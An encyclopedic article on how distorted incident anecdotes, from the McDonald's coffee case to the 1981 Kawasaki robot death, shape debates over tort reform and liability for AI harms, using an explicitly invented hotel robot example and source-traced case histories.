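# Distorted incident anecdotes and their influence on AI liability debates

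## Liability, tort reform and the kinds of distorted story

People who argue about who should pay for harm from artificial intelligence often argue from single cases, such as a factory robot that killed a worker or a customer who sued over a cup of coffee. An incident anecdote is a short account of one failure or lawsuit, told to make a general point. Many are accurate, but others describe events that never happened, or real events with important facts changed or missing. Scholars, campaigners and legislators repeat these distorted anecdotes alongside the accurate ones. Writers on AI liability also borrow from accidents that have nothing to do with AI. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil uses rubble from a dynamite blast and a neighbour's pet tiger to open his argument that AI developers should pay for the harm they do. Courts have given such writers little to use instead.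 Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who owes damages when an AI agent does harm, or how careful its makers have to be.

### An accident that never happened

A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. American tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case, so the same injury can have different legal consequences in different states.

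In this invented example, a hotel leases a wheeled porter robot. The company that built the robot is the developer, and the hotel, which puts it to use, is the deployer. A caterer working at a wedding in the hotel is the user, and loads the robot with plates well beyond the weight limit printed on its side. The hotel has switched off the robot's corridor speed limit to get through a busy weekend. A guest has wandered into a staff corridor and is kneeling to tie her shoe. The robot's vision software does not detect her, and the robot runs into her and breaks her hip. The developer's tests had shown that the software often missed people close to the floor, but the developer left this out of the manual. The guest's losses are $100,000.

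To win a negligence claim, she must prove that a defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her an injury the law recognises. Causation requires both that the injury would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated that sort of injury. She has a decent case against all three, because the hotel turned off a safety feature, the caterer ignored a label, and the developer knew about the blind spot.

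Foreseeability is easy to show here because of the tests, but it is harder with AI agents built on language models. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that a developer cannot predict which false output a model will produce, nor a user which steps an agent will take, so foreseeability becomes a fiction that courts apply after the fact. Whether that is right depends on how specifically one describes the harm. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers under a senior judge, issued a non-binding statement on AI harms under English law in July 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thinks a developer or deployer is very likely liable for what an AI does autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". On that view, they need not have foreseen the exact collision if collisions with people on the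 floor were foreseeable. This seems the better reading of the ordinary rule, though it leaves open how broad a "kind" may be.

The guest could also rely on product liability, a maker's or seller's legal responsibility for harm from a defective product. This liability is usually strict, meaning that she need not prove carelessness. She must show that a commercial seller supplied the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused her injury. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) repeats the standard American list of defects: a flaw in manufacturing, a flaw in design, and inadequate instructions or warnings. The porter robot arguably has a bad design and certainly has a bad manual. Courts adopted strict liability partly because a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the person it injures.

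All this depends on the robot being a physical product. If the hotel's booking chatbot had misled the guest, her position would be much weaker. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that plainly applies to AI developers today. Negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional loss, so if a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer may not be liable, and possibly no one else is either. English law has a similar gap, since strict product liability there typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product, according to *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), from SCL, a society of technology lawyers. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling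 AI Liability*, argue that different uses of AI call for different liability rules. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to guide courts on these points, began in October 2024 and was still in draft in June 2026.

Anecdotes often mix up different kinds of damages. Compensatory damages aim to make the guest whole by covering her hospital bills, lost wages, and noneconomic harm such as pain. Punitive damages, awarded on top of these in exceptional cases, punish a defendant for egregious conduct. Suppose the jury, angry about the test results, adds $1.5 million in punitive damages against the developer, and the judge cuts them to $200,000.

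### Who pays

The jury must also divide the fault. In this example, it assigns 40% to the developer, 30% to the hotel, 20% to the caterer and 10% to the guest. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main American rules for turning such percentages into money. Leaving punitive damages aside, these rules give very different results for the guest's $100,000.

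| Rule | The guest collects | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence (her award shrinks by her own share), with each defendant liable only for its own share | $90,000 | Developer $40,000, hotel $30,000, caterer $20,000 |
| The same rule, but the developer is bankrupt | $50,000 | Hotel $30,000, caterer $20,000 |
| Comparative negligence with joint and several liability (any defendant may have to pay everything), developer bankrupt | $90,000 | The hotel alone, if she chooses |
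| Contributory negligence (any fault of her own bars the claim) | Nothing | Nobody |

Many states use a compromise in which the victim's award shrinks with her share of fault and drops to zero once that share reaches a threshold, usually 50% or 51%. Under a 50% bar, a guest with $100,000 in damages collects $51,000 if she is 49% at fault and nothing if she is 50% at fault, so a juror who adds one point to her share can eliminate her award. In England, contributory negligence is a milder rule under which the court may reduce the damages, but never to nothing.

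Small changes in the facts would again change who pays. If a hotel employee had overloaded the robot, the hotel would be liable for the employee's 20% as well as its own 30%, because employers are liable for torts that staff commit in the course of their work. Some deployers cannot escape liability to the victim by blaming the developer. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, gives the taskforce's example of a National Health Service trust whose patient is harmed by a defect in a developer's AI tool. The law firm Mills & Reeve adds that the trust may then claim a contribution from the developer, so the trust may not bear the whole cost in the end. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and security, sensibly proposes that users' responsibility should grow with their capacity to make an informed decision. In this case, the caterer could read the weight label but could not have known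 about the blind spot.

An AI system is not a legal person, cannot be a defendant and has no money, but many people still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 American participants to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, and 36% of them assigned the system some of the fault. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts. Because that range is so wide, the study is better evidence that this shift happens than of how often it happens.

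### Tort reform and its opponents

Tort reform is the movement, mainly American, to limit lawsuits and damages. According to the American Tort Reform Association's *ATRA at a Glance*, a council of engineering companies founded the association in 1986 and the American Medical Association joined soon afterwards. By the association's own count, more than 45 states have since enacted parts of its agenda. Reformers have long wanted to cap noneconomic and punitive damages and to end joint and several liability. Ending the latter would cost the guest in the hotel case $40,000 if the developer went bankrupt. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), manufacturers and insurers consider many product liability judgments unwarranted or excessive. Consumer groups, injured people and their lawyers answer that strong liability is needed for "adequate compensation" and gives makers a reason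 to build safe products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). Fact sheets on the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Tort Reforms* page add that caps hurt only the most seriously injured. The two sides also disagree about the name. In *New poll*, Everett (2026) reported that supporters in Alabama speak of "lawsuit reform" and trial lawyers of "civil justice restrictions". The political divide is less neat than it once was, as Klibanoff (2026) found plaintiffs' lawyers funding populist Republicans in *Trial lawyers reclaim political clout in Texas GOP's MAGA wing*.

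### Four kinds of distortion and a fifth case

An anecdote can be distorted in four ways, and each can shift blame. This section treats the hotel accident as a real event that people later retell.

The simplest distortion is a made-up story. Someone might tell of a guest at another hotel who threw herself in front of a porter robot and won $5 million, when no such guest, hotel or lawsuit existed. Folklorists call such a story a contemporary legend when people pass it on as true and recent without a source that anyone could check. This one mostly blames the guest, but also the jury that supposedly believed her. Someone could as easily make up a story that blames the robot, such as one in which it hunts guests through the corridors.

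Other anecdotes have a real event behind them but get a detail wrong. Some errors are harmless, such as giving the guest's age as 68 when she is 70. An error matters if correcting it would change how a reasonable person divides the fault. Suppose a reporter writes that the robot "attacked" the guest. A juror who believes this may move the developer's 40 points to the robot, since the software seems to have acted of its own will. Told that a robot cannot bear fault, the juror might spread those points evenly over the four people and companies. The developer's share falls from 40% to 10%, the guest's rises from 10% to 20%, and her $90,000 becomes $80,000. The more frightening version of the story has reduced what the developer owes. California law already forbids defendants to plead that their AI acted autonomously, as Ramakrishnan notes, but a statute about defences does not control how a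 juror pictures the event. Errors can also hurt the developer, for instance if the reporter writes that it had seen the robot injure other guests when it had only seen test results.

A story can also mislead when every statement in it is true. A hotel guest did kneel in a staff corridor to tie her shoe, and a jury did award her more than a million dollars, but she looks like an opportunist if the story omits the hidden test results, the disabled speed limit and the judge's reduction of the award. The political scientists William Haltom and Michael McCann call a lawsuit reduced to a simple moral story about greed or folly a "tort tale". The standard example is the 1994 case of a woman badly burned by McDonald's coffee. Sociology Lens' *On Civil Litigation, Part 1* lists stock beliefs that such tales encourage, including that plaintiffs are greedy and that they blame others for injuries they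 caused themselves. Omissions can also favor plaintiffs. A story that left out the kneeling and the overloaded plates would show only a company that hid its test results.

Some distorted stories begin as hypotheticals that somebody retells as real events. This is what would most likely happen to this page's invented hotel robot: a reader drops the word "invented" and writes that a hotel robot once ran a guest down. Legal scholars use hypotheticals all the time, for good reasons. Ramakrishnan introduces the fraudulent sales agent with the word "suppose", and the example is honest as long as retellings keep that word. But the author of a hypothetical chooses its facts. If a professor arguing for strict liability imagines a developer that hides its tests, the developer is at fault because the professor wrote the example that way. Retold as news, the example looks like evidence that developers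 hide tests. A patient reader can often trace such a story because, unlike a legend, it has an author and a first text.

In the fifth case, the story is true and complete but the event is rare, and it can mislead as badly as a distorted story. Sociology Lens mentions the Washington judge who sued a dry cleaner for $54 million over a lost pair of trousers, a real lawsuit but far from the norm. If the hotel accident were the only injury in ten million robot trips, an accurate report of it, including who was at fault, would still give readers the wrong idea of the danger. Unless readers know the total number of trips or lawsuits, they may favour a rule designed for the rare case.

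### Falsehood, belief and effect

A false story in a legislator's speech is not enough to show that the story produced the law. That takes separate evidence that the story is false, that people believe it, and that it changes a judgment or a law. Each of these can be true without the others. An audience may enjoy a tall tale without believing it, and a juror may believe one and still follow the evidence.

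Fact-checkers work from sources close to the event, such as court files, verdict forms, accident investigations and the earliest news reports, which give the best evidence that an anecdote is false. An incident database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms, is a useful starting point, but its compilers rely mostly on news reports and can repeat the reporters' mistakes. An invented lawsuit is harder to refute than a distorted account of a real one, because a search that finds no record may have missed the right court.

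To find out what people believe, researchers can survey them, or have them read a story in an experiment and see what they remember and pass on. Content analysis, which codes and counts what a sample of texts says, measures what readers had the chance to see but cannot establish what they took from it. Surveys can measure an opinion without showing what produced it. The American Tort Reform Association cites its 2003 survey, in which 85% of Americans agreed that too many frivolous lawsuits clog the courts. Even setting aside who commissioned it, that result doesn't show which anecdotes, if any, led people to this general opinion.

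The effects of distorted stories are the hardest to establish. An experiment can give one group of mock jurors the distorted version and another the full one and compare their verdicts, but no real money changes hands. Real verdicts involve real money but don't offer that comparison. Their verdict forms also have no line for the AI system, so they can't show how much blame jurors would have put on it. Nguyen and colleagues cite a comparison by Best and Donohue, who found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to put a victim above 50% fault than juries in states without a bar. Those states may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that the rule caused the difference. Campaign documents can show that a lobby chose a story and paid to spread it, and hearing transcripts can show that a legislator repeated it. Neither can show that a vote depended on the story, because a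 legislator who already favours a bill has good reason to look for stories that support it.

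## Lawsuit legends traced to their sources

In the early 2000s, a lawyer forwarded an email describing seven recent jury verdicts to Shari Seidman Diamond, who teaches law and psychology at Northwestern University. He thought they might help her explain to students why most lawsuits settle, but Diamond (2003) explains in *Truth, Justice, and the Jury* that none of the seven cases existed. In one story, a woman in Austin, Texas, supposedly won $780,000 after she broke her ankle tripping over her own toddler son in a furniture shop. In another, a burglar in Pennsylvania won half a million dollars for mental anguish after he got stuck for eight days in the garage of the house he had robbed, living on Pepsi and dry dog food. In a third, a man in Oklahoma won $1.75 million from the maker of his motor home, which had crashed after he set the cruise control and went to the back to make coffee.

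### Looking for the lawsuit

Diamond and a reference librarian, Marcia Lehr, searched court records, publications that report jury verdicts, and newspapers from the time. They also asked the heads of local bar association committees on tort law, and wrote to Winnebago, the motor-home maker, which replied that there was "no truth to this story". Some copies of the email ended with an appeal for tort reform signed with the name of an attorney in Dayton, Ohio, but neither she nor her firm existed.

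The result is convincing because all seven entries gave a plaintiff's name, a place and a date, and none of them turned up, although a search like this can miss the right court. A vaguer story, such as one about a friend of a friend somewhere in Ohio, would be nearly impossible to refute this way.

Folklorists start from the story itself, collecting and dating as many versions as they can find and noting which details stay the same and which change. The law professor Marc Galanter adds in *An Oil Strike in Hell* (1998) that a contemporary legend usually follows a formula and exists in several versions, none of them authoritative. Comparing versions is useful alongside court files, which can show what happened to a real plaintiff, because the variants show how tellers later changed her story.

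### Galanter's account of legal legends

Galanter used the term "jaundiced view" for the belief that Americans sue over trifles and that juries award fortunes to undeserving people. He sorted the statements that make up this view into three kinds. Global characterisations describe the whole legal system, as when an insurer's advertisement called it "berserk", and cannot be checked until the speaker offers something more specific. Atrocity stories present single outrageous cases as typical. Claims about aggregate patterns often include a number and are testable in principle.

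One atrocity story he traced concerns Judith Haimes, a Philadelphia psychic who had an allergic reaction to the dye injected for a CAT scan. She said the headaches that followed had taken away her psychic powers. The judge told the jurors to ignore that claim and consider only the immediate reaction of nausea, welts and hives. In March 1986 they awarded her $988,000 anyway. The judge set the award aside that August, and she finally lost the case in 1991. In July 1991 the writer Peter Huber retold the story in Forbes and mentioned that the judge had thrown out the verdict. A month later the President's Council on Competitiveness, a White House body, quoted Huber's sentence about the million-dollar award but left out the next one, about the judge, and added that such stories were becoming "almost commonplace".

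The council's chairman, Vice President Dan Quayle, made another aggregate claim the same month when he asked the American Bar Association whether America really needed 70% of the world's lawyers. Galanter found an older version, two-thirds, in a 1982 newspaper that quoted James Spensley, a law lecturer in Denver. When Galanter telephoned him ten years later, Spensley could not recall where he had got it. Galanter estimated that the share was under a third and probably about a quarter. His estimate is rough because countries define lawyers differently, but 70% was far too high by any definition.

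Galanter also examined the ten "horror stories" on the American Tort Reform Association's website in February 1998. Four described only outrageous claims, with no outcome, and in two others the plaintiff had lost. Only one described a court's award to an individual, a West Virginia shop worker who won more than $2 million after hurting her back opening a pickle jar. He looked up the decision and found that the punitive damages were mainly for how her employer treated her after the injury. It had refused to take her back and then, when she negotiated a return, had retaliated by giving her work that its managers knew might injure her again. The state's highest court reduced the punitive damages but upheld $2.2 million for the retaliation. The website entry omitted the employer's conduct.

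Galanter gives several reasons why such beliefs have survived two decades of research against them. Courts keep crude statistics and many settlements are secret, so few people can look up what an ordinary case is like. They rely instead on the vivid cases they remember, and overestimate how common these are. News reports add to the error by heavily over-representing large wins by plaintiffs. Consultants, lawyers and politicians also profit from alarm about lawsuits, and frightening forecasts are hard to dismiss because even experts struggle to predict trial outcomes. Finally, people want legal remedies for themselves but scorn others' eagerness to use them.

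His evidence for these reasons varies in strength. Some of it comes from two surveys by the Conference Board, a business research group. In the first, risk managers at 232 large companies, who deal with liability directly, reported that it had little effect on their business. In the second, published a year later, 47% of chief executives said they had discontinued products because of it. Galanter suspects that the executives, being further from the lawsuits, had formed their views from the media. He may be right, but only about 14% of the executives approached gave usable answers, and those worried about liability may have been more likely to reply.

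Galanter also disagrees in part with Stephen Daniels and Joanne Martin, who study civil juries and the politics of tort reform and portray reformers as calculating strategists. He accepts that there is plenty of calculation, but he thinks many reformers believe what they say, so a lobbyist who repeats a false story is not necessarily lying. His title comes from an old joke in which an oilman finds heaven's section for oilmen full, spreads a rumour of an oil strike in hell, watches the others leave, and finally follows them in case the rumour is true.

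Lobbyists and conservatives are not the only people who believe such things. The left-wing Monthly Review repeated the 70% figure. A president of Harvard was among those who accepted a pair of lists, put together by a Fort Worth activist in 1982, that contrasted the school problems of the 1940s, such as chewing gum, with the drugs and assaults of the 1980s. Scholars and officials repeated for years that 80% of the Environmental Protection Agency's rules ended up in court, until the political scientist Cary Coglianese calculated a rate of 26% for 1987 to 1991. Tort reformers see legends on the other side too. Overlawyered's *Lawsuit urban legends* (2003), from a blog critical of litigation, calls the case of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for fires in rear-end crashes, "perhaps the most famous anti-reform urban legend of all".

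### The motor home on cruise control

The story of the driver who leaves the wheel is much older than the lawsuit attached to it. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, the folklorist Jan Harold Brunvand placed the legend's origin in the late 1970s, when cruise control first became available in motor homes. The variants Snopes has collected differ mainly in who the driver is, why the driver leaves the wheel, and how much money is involved.

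| Version | Driver | Reason for leaving the wheel | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunvand, 1987 | A woman with a new van | Her baby is crying | Allstate, an insurer |
| Internet, 1993 | An old Chinese man in a motor home | None given | Nobody |
| Internet, 1995 | A man with a new van | To get a beer | Nobody |
| Emailed list, 2002 | Mr Grazinski | To make coffee | Winnebago: $1.75 million and a new motor home |
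| Emailed list, 2009 | Mrs Merv Grazinski | To make a sandwich | Winnebago: the same |

In every version the driver treats cruise control as if the vehicle could steer itself, and in the 1995 version he tells the paramedics he thought he had an autopilot. That makes it an early legend about self-driving vehicles, and at first it mocked people who misunderstood machines. Brunvand remarked that car legends of this type tend to ridicule a woman, a foreigner or an old person, and a version popular in the mid-1980s was about a rich student from the Middle East. Jokes about injury claims have a similar history. Galanter (2000), in *The Conniving Claimant*, found that jokes from the early twentieth century often made the person faking an accident Jewish, and that the prejudice later turned into a general complaint about frivolous suits. Grazinski's Polish surname may be a remnant of the same habit,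 though that is only a guess.

The jury award was a late addition to the story. The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Misleading Anecdotes About Lawsuits* describes a list of six invented cases that had been circulating since May 2001, and Snopes dates the Grazinski entry's first appearance on such a list to the spring of 2002. That fits Diamond's copy, which had seven entries. Someone seems to have taken an old joke, given it a name, a date and an award, and added it to the list. By then the story had lost an important detail from the 1987 version, in which a salesman told the woman that the van would practically drive itself. A real plaintiff with that evidence would have had a respectable argument that the seller had misled her. The Grazinski version has no salesman, so his only complaint is that the handbook did not tell him to stay in his seat.

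The oldest known copy of a version shows only that the version is at least that old. Snopes dates the change from Mr to Mrs Grazinski to September 2009, but the blog post *Feeling Better Now?* (November 2007) already has Mrs Grazinski and her sandwich. A copy of the *Stella Awards* (2004) on an Australian caravan owners' forum still has a man making coffee, although he is now driving home from a football game. The change probably happened between 2004 and 2007.

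The lists became known as the Stella Awards, after Stella Liebeck, the woman in the McDonald's coffee case. Randy Cassingham, who writes the newsletter This is True, began collecting real lawsuits under the same name because readers kept sending him the invented ones. In This is True's *G. Gordon Stella*, he complains that many radio shows and newspaper columnists had used the false list without checking it. The Washington Post reported in 2003 that Mort Zuckerman, the owner of U.S. News & World Report, had cited two of its cases. In 2009 the blog of Good Sam, a camping organisation, presented Mrs Grazinski as that year's winner.

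People with different interests have denied the story. Out-Law, a British law firm's news service, found that neither Grazinski nor the lawsuit had ever existed, and reported that American trial lawyers objected to the lists for harming their profession's reputation. *Tort Reform?*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the awards phony. The story kept circulating despite the denials, and Woodbury wrote *Man puts RV on cruise control, walks back to make coffee* because a copy had arrived in his inbox the day before.

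### Charles Bigbee's telephone booth

Charles Bigbee's lawsuit was real. On 30 May 1986 President Ronald Reagan described the case to the American Tort Reform Association, saying that a man in California was using a public telephone booth when an allegedly drunk driver crashed into it. "You might be startled to hear whom he sued," Reagan said, according to the transcript at the Reagan Library (1986), and named the telephone company and associated firms. He then described a man who won more than a million dollars after a heart attack while starting a lawnmower. He said such results had become all but commonplace, and cited the growing number of awards of a million dollars or more. That number counts large awards, which may be reasonable when the injury is severe enough.

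Reagan correctly said that the court had ruled a jury could find the companies liable, but he left out facts given in the Supreme Court of California's opinion, *Bigbee v. Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co* (1983). Shortly after midnight on 2 November 1974, Bigbee was in a booth outside a liquor store in Inglewood, 15 feet from a six-lane road. He saw the car coming and tried to get out, but the door jammed. A man standing next to the booth waited several seconds before he ran and still got clear. Twenty months earlier, another car had hit a booth on the same spot. The companies had then put up three steel posts between the booths and the parking lot, but none between the booths and the road. Bigbee had also sued the driver and the businesses that had allegedly served her alcohol, and they settled. A listener to Reagan's version could easily suppose that Bigbee had ignored the driver and sued only the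 company with money.

The trial judge ended the case before it reached a jury. The Supreme Court decided only that jurors could reasonably think such a crash foreseeable, so the case should go on. It did not decide whether the telephone company was at fault. Within a day, UPI's *The California Supreme Court, overturning a lower court's decision* (1983) wrongly reported that the court had ruled that the company failed to use due care, then quoted the chief justice's words about what a jury could find. In a later retelling, which survives in an Alaska Legislature file, the party that might have to pay is the manufacturer of the booth.

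Tort reformers made a serious legal case against the ruling. Attorney General Edwin Meese (1986), speaking two months before Reagan, objected that the court had mentioned the companies' probable insurance. He saw the decision as a classic example of judges moving the cost of an injury from whoever was at fault to whoever could pay. The Court of Appeal had sided with the companies in 1982. In the passage that the legal research service Alexi reproduces, the judges treated the drunk driver's crime as the legal cause of the injury and thought the accident too unusual to foresee. Kroninger, the only Supreme Court justice to dissent, wrote that the booth offered, if anything, more protection than the pavement beside it, and that the ruling went far towards making every roadside business an insurer against stray cars.

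Kroninger makes a good argument about where the booth stood but does not address the door. Meese left out both the door and the earlier crash. Someone who knew about both might still agree with Kroninger about the location, but would hardly be surprised that a man sued the owner of a booth he could not get out of.

Bigbee responded in July 1986, when consumer groups brought him to testify before a House committee. He told the committee that the President and the media had distorted his case, and that talking about it might show why people injured through the fault of others deserve compensation. He had lost a leg and could no longer work. He died in 1994, aged 52. The Center for Justice & Democracy, which opposes tort reform, reports the testimony, but its account also differs slightly from the court's. It puts the booth near "a known hazardous intersection", whereas the court described a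 straight, level stretch of road with an entrance to a parking lot. *Frivolous Lawsuits That Weren't Actually That Frivolous*, an article on the entertainment site Grunge, repeats the claim about a dangerous intersection and adds that the defendants eventually settled for an undisclosed amount, but it is a weak source for how the case ended.

### Stella Liebeck's coffee

Liebeck, who was 79, was in the passenger seat of a stationary car when she put her coffee between her legs to free both hands for the lid. In Good Sam's version, she took the lid off, put the cup between her legs and drove off. A reader who wrote to the advice columnist Ann Landers in 1995 wanted to know how fast Liebeck's grandson's sports car had been going.

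Diamond's account of the facts relies on *Java Jive* (McCann, Haltom and Bloom, 2001), a history of how Liebeck's case against McDonald's became a symbol. The coffee gave Liebeck third-degree burns, which go through the full thickness of the skin. She needed skin grafts, was partly disabled for up to two years and had permanent scars. The company's manual required coffee at 180 to 190 degrees Fahrenheit (82 to 88 Celsius), and one of its quality assurance supervisors admitted at trial that coffee that hot was a hazard. McDonald's had received more than 700 complaints of burns in the previous ten years and had paid over $500,000 to settle some of them.

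Liebeck first wrote to McDonald's without a lawyer, asking it to check the machine or reconsider its temperatures, and to pay her costs. The company offered $800. Just before the trial, it turned down a mediator's recommendation to settle for $225,000. Jurors told interviewers that they had at first thought the case a waste of their time. The jury set her compensatory damages at $200,000, then took off 20% for her share of the fault, leaving $160,000. It added $2.7 million in punitive damages, an estimate of two days of McDonald's coffee sales. The judge refused a new trial and cut the punitive damages to $480,000, three times her compensatory damages, which brought the total to $640,000. Far fewer newspapers reported this cut than had reported the verdict. The two sides then settled confidentially, for no more than $600,000 according to a law review note that Galanter cites.

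Writers who sympathise with Liebeck also disagree on details, though not in ways that change the outline of the case. Galanter puts her original request at about $11,000, while the Center for Justice & Democracy, following her lawyer's account, says she offered to settle for $20,000. The Center also describes the 700 complaints as 700 people burned, although a complaint is not proof of a burn.

Someone could accept all these facts and still think she should have lost. The 700 complaints show that McDonald's knew its coffee burned people, but not that the coffee was unreasonably dangerous, which depends on how many cups the company sold. The Wall Street Journal reported in 1994 that an expert for McDonald's told the jury it sold about a billion cups a year. At that rate, there was fewer than one complaint per ten million cups. Jurors apparently found this argument callous, but a regulator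 comparing risks would have to take it seriously.

Judges have also accepted the argument that people already know coffee is hot. In McMahon v. Bunn-O-Matic (1998), a couple sued the maker of a coffee machine after spilled coffee badly burned the wife, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that consumers can learn about the dangers of hot drinks from ordinary experience, as they do with matches and knives, and that a warning long enough to explain how severe a burn can be might work no better than a short one. He also noted an industry standard under which home coffee makers make coffee at 170 to 205 degrees, a range that includes the temperature at McDonald's. That is in tension with Galanter's statement that McDonald's served its coffee about 20 degrees hotter than was standard in the trade. In Bogle v McDonald's Restaurants (2002), an English judge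 dismissed a group of claims against McDonald's itself, partly because customers want their drinks hot and know that they can scald.

These decisions do not show that the Liebeck jury was wrong. Easterbrook was judging a different defendant on different evidence, and no appeals court reviewed the Liebeck verdict because the parties settled. Everybody expects a coffee spill to hurt, but few expect skin grafts. The strength of Liebeck's claim depends on whether that ordinary knowledge is enough or whether a seller should warn of an injury far worse than its customers imagine. The invented details, such as the moving car, are irrelevant to this, but they make it easy to dismiss her claim without addressing the question.

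### Evidence of effect

Diamond suggests several harms these stories could cause, though tracing a story to its source cannot show how it affected the people who heard it. Companies may settle weak claims because they fear irrational juries, injured people may file hopeless suits because they think juries will believe anything, and jurors may come to see their own service as worthless. She does not claim to have measured these effects.

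The limited testimony available is mixed. Galanter quotes researchers who studied lawyers paid a share of their clients' winnings. They thought the campaign about a litigation explosion had brought these lawyers more calls, because people had come to expect money whenever something went wrong. Daniels and Martin (2025), in *The Rule of Law is Fragile*, quote a lawyer who closed a practice partly because, in the lawyer's view, "propaganda" from insurers and big business had made juries less generous. Both could be true, with more people asking for money and juries awarding less. But lawyers whose verdicts are shrinking cannot tell from their own practice whether the cause is propaganda, weaker cases or a new statute.

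The folklorist Gary Alan Fine concluded that contemporary legends have minimal effects on a society's basic economic and social structure. Galanter replied that this sets a high standard, and that lawsuit legends have had important effects on politics and culture. His evidence is mostly that powerful people repeated the legends, and those people may already have agreed with them. He reports one attempt at correction, in South Carolina, where researchers published accurate figures on lawsuits and jury awards. The estimates of lawyers, doctors and legislators hardly improved afterwards, but the figures influenced some of the legislators and staff most concerned with the issue.

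## The 1981 Kawasaki robot death in legal writing on AI

In 1981, an industrial robot crushed a repairman in a Japanese factory. In a well-known version of the accident that entered the law journals, the robot decided to kill him. The driver in the Grazinski legend made a similar mistake in thinking a machine could steer itself, but that story was told to mock him, while legal writing on AI tells the robot story seriously.

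### The accident at Akashi

Kenji Urada, 37, died in July 1981 at the Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, western Japan, where he worked. The local labour standards office did not reveal the details until December. The blog post *Homicidial robot* (2020) reproduces what seems to be a newspaper report from the week they were revealed. Urada had entered a prohibited area around a robot to repair it, and the robot's arm pinned him against a gear-cutting machine.

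Accounts differ on how the worker reached the robot. According to The Hustle's *What happens when a robot kills someone?*, which shows a UPI headline from December 1981, he opened a safety barrier, which should have cut the robot's power. Hale (2024), in *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago*, writes that the worker leapt over a chain fence and reportedly switched the robot on by accident. The difference matters for blame. If he opened the barrier and the power stayed on, a safety device failed, and whoever built or maintained it bears some responsibility. If he jumped over, the device was never triggered, and an employer could say that he caused the accident himself.

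The fullest account is probably *Safety problems with Industrial Robots and FTA* (Kawaguchi, Sugimoto and colleagues, 1982), a technical note from the Labour Ministry's safety research institute. It does not give the victim's name or the date or place of the accident, but the details fit Urada. The man noticed a fault in a shaving machine, a gear-finishing machine that worked with a robot. He turned off the switch that linked the two, adjusted the shaving machine by hand, and turned the link back on. The robot had been on standby behind him, and its arm extended to full length and pressed him against the machine. If this was Urada, it is slightly wrong to say that he started the robot by accident, because he meant to restore the link. He presumably did not realise that the arm would move at once or that he was standing in its way.

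The same note explains why that mistake is easy to make. A robot in automatic mode can stand still while it waits for a signal from the machine next to it. It looks off, but the signal will start it without anyone pressing a start button. Even a slow arm is dangerous then, because people who don't expect it to move can't dodge it.

Japanese safety specialists call the accident the "Urada case". Fujimori's *産業用ロボットの特別規制について*, a paper for the health ministry on robot regulation, attributes Urada's death to ruptured internal organs after the robot's arm pressed on his back. Fujimori treats the accident as an example of a common pattern, in which a worker reaches in to deal with a stoppage and the robot suddenly resumes normal operation, so the robot was apparently doing its ordinary job when it killed him.

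Japan had no rules specifically for industrial robots in 1981. In 1983 the government required employers to fence them off or take equivalent precautions, to stop them for repairs in most cases, and to train the people who program and inspect them. Manufacturers had only a general duty to try to make machines safe. The rules define an industrial robot as a machine with an arm and a memory that moves automatically according to stored information, so a machine can qualify without sensing anything.

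People already disagreed in the 1980s about who was to blame for robot accidents. In 1985 the International Labour Organization cited a death that must be Urada's and attributed most robot mishaps to human error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. Kawaguchi and colleagues had earlier traced about half of 18 reported near misses to faults in the machines. They argued that employers and makers should not put the whole burden of safety on people, and that robots would have to detect anyone approaching and react safely. They presented this as a goal for the future, which suggests that factory robots in 1981 mostly could not do it. In 1987 a Labour Ministry official counted ten robot deaths in nine years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots* reported. Six of them happened when a robot made an unexpected movement, such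 as turning left instead of right.

Kawasaki also made robots. Kawasaki Robotics' *From the Birth of Industrial Robots in the United States* describes how the company brought the American Unimate to Japan and began making it there, and Kawasaki reportedly built the Akashi robot under the same licence. If so, one company was the robot's maker, its deployer and the victim's employer, which would make it unusually simple to decide who should be held responsible for the death.

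### Hallevy's version

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, made the case famous among lawyers without naming Urada. His *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) describes a Japanese motorcycle factory where an "artificial-intelligence robot" killed an employee working near it. In his account, the robot "erroneously identified the employee as a threat to its mission", calculated that the most efficient solution was to push him into the machine beside him, did so with its hydraulic arm, and went back to work. Hallevy remarks that this is unfortunately not science fiction, and asks who should be liable for the killing.

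Most serious crimes require both forbidden conduct and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or knowledge. A machine that crushes someone can meet something like the conduct requirement, and almost all of Hallevy's changes to the story help to add the guilty state of mind.

| Detail | Accounts of the accident | Hallevy's version | What the change supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | An arm repeating stored movements | An AI robot | Something that might have a mind |
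| What it registered | No sign that it could detect people | It identified the worker as a threat | Perception and a mistaken belief |
| Why the arm moved | It restarted, probably when Urada restored the link | It calculated the most efficient way to remove the threat | Deliberation and purpose |
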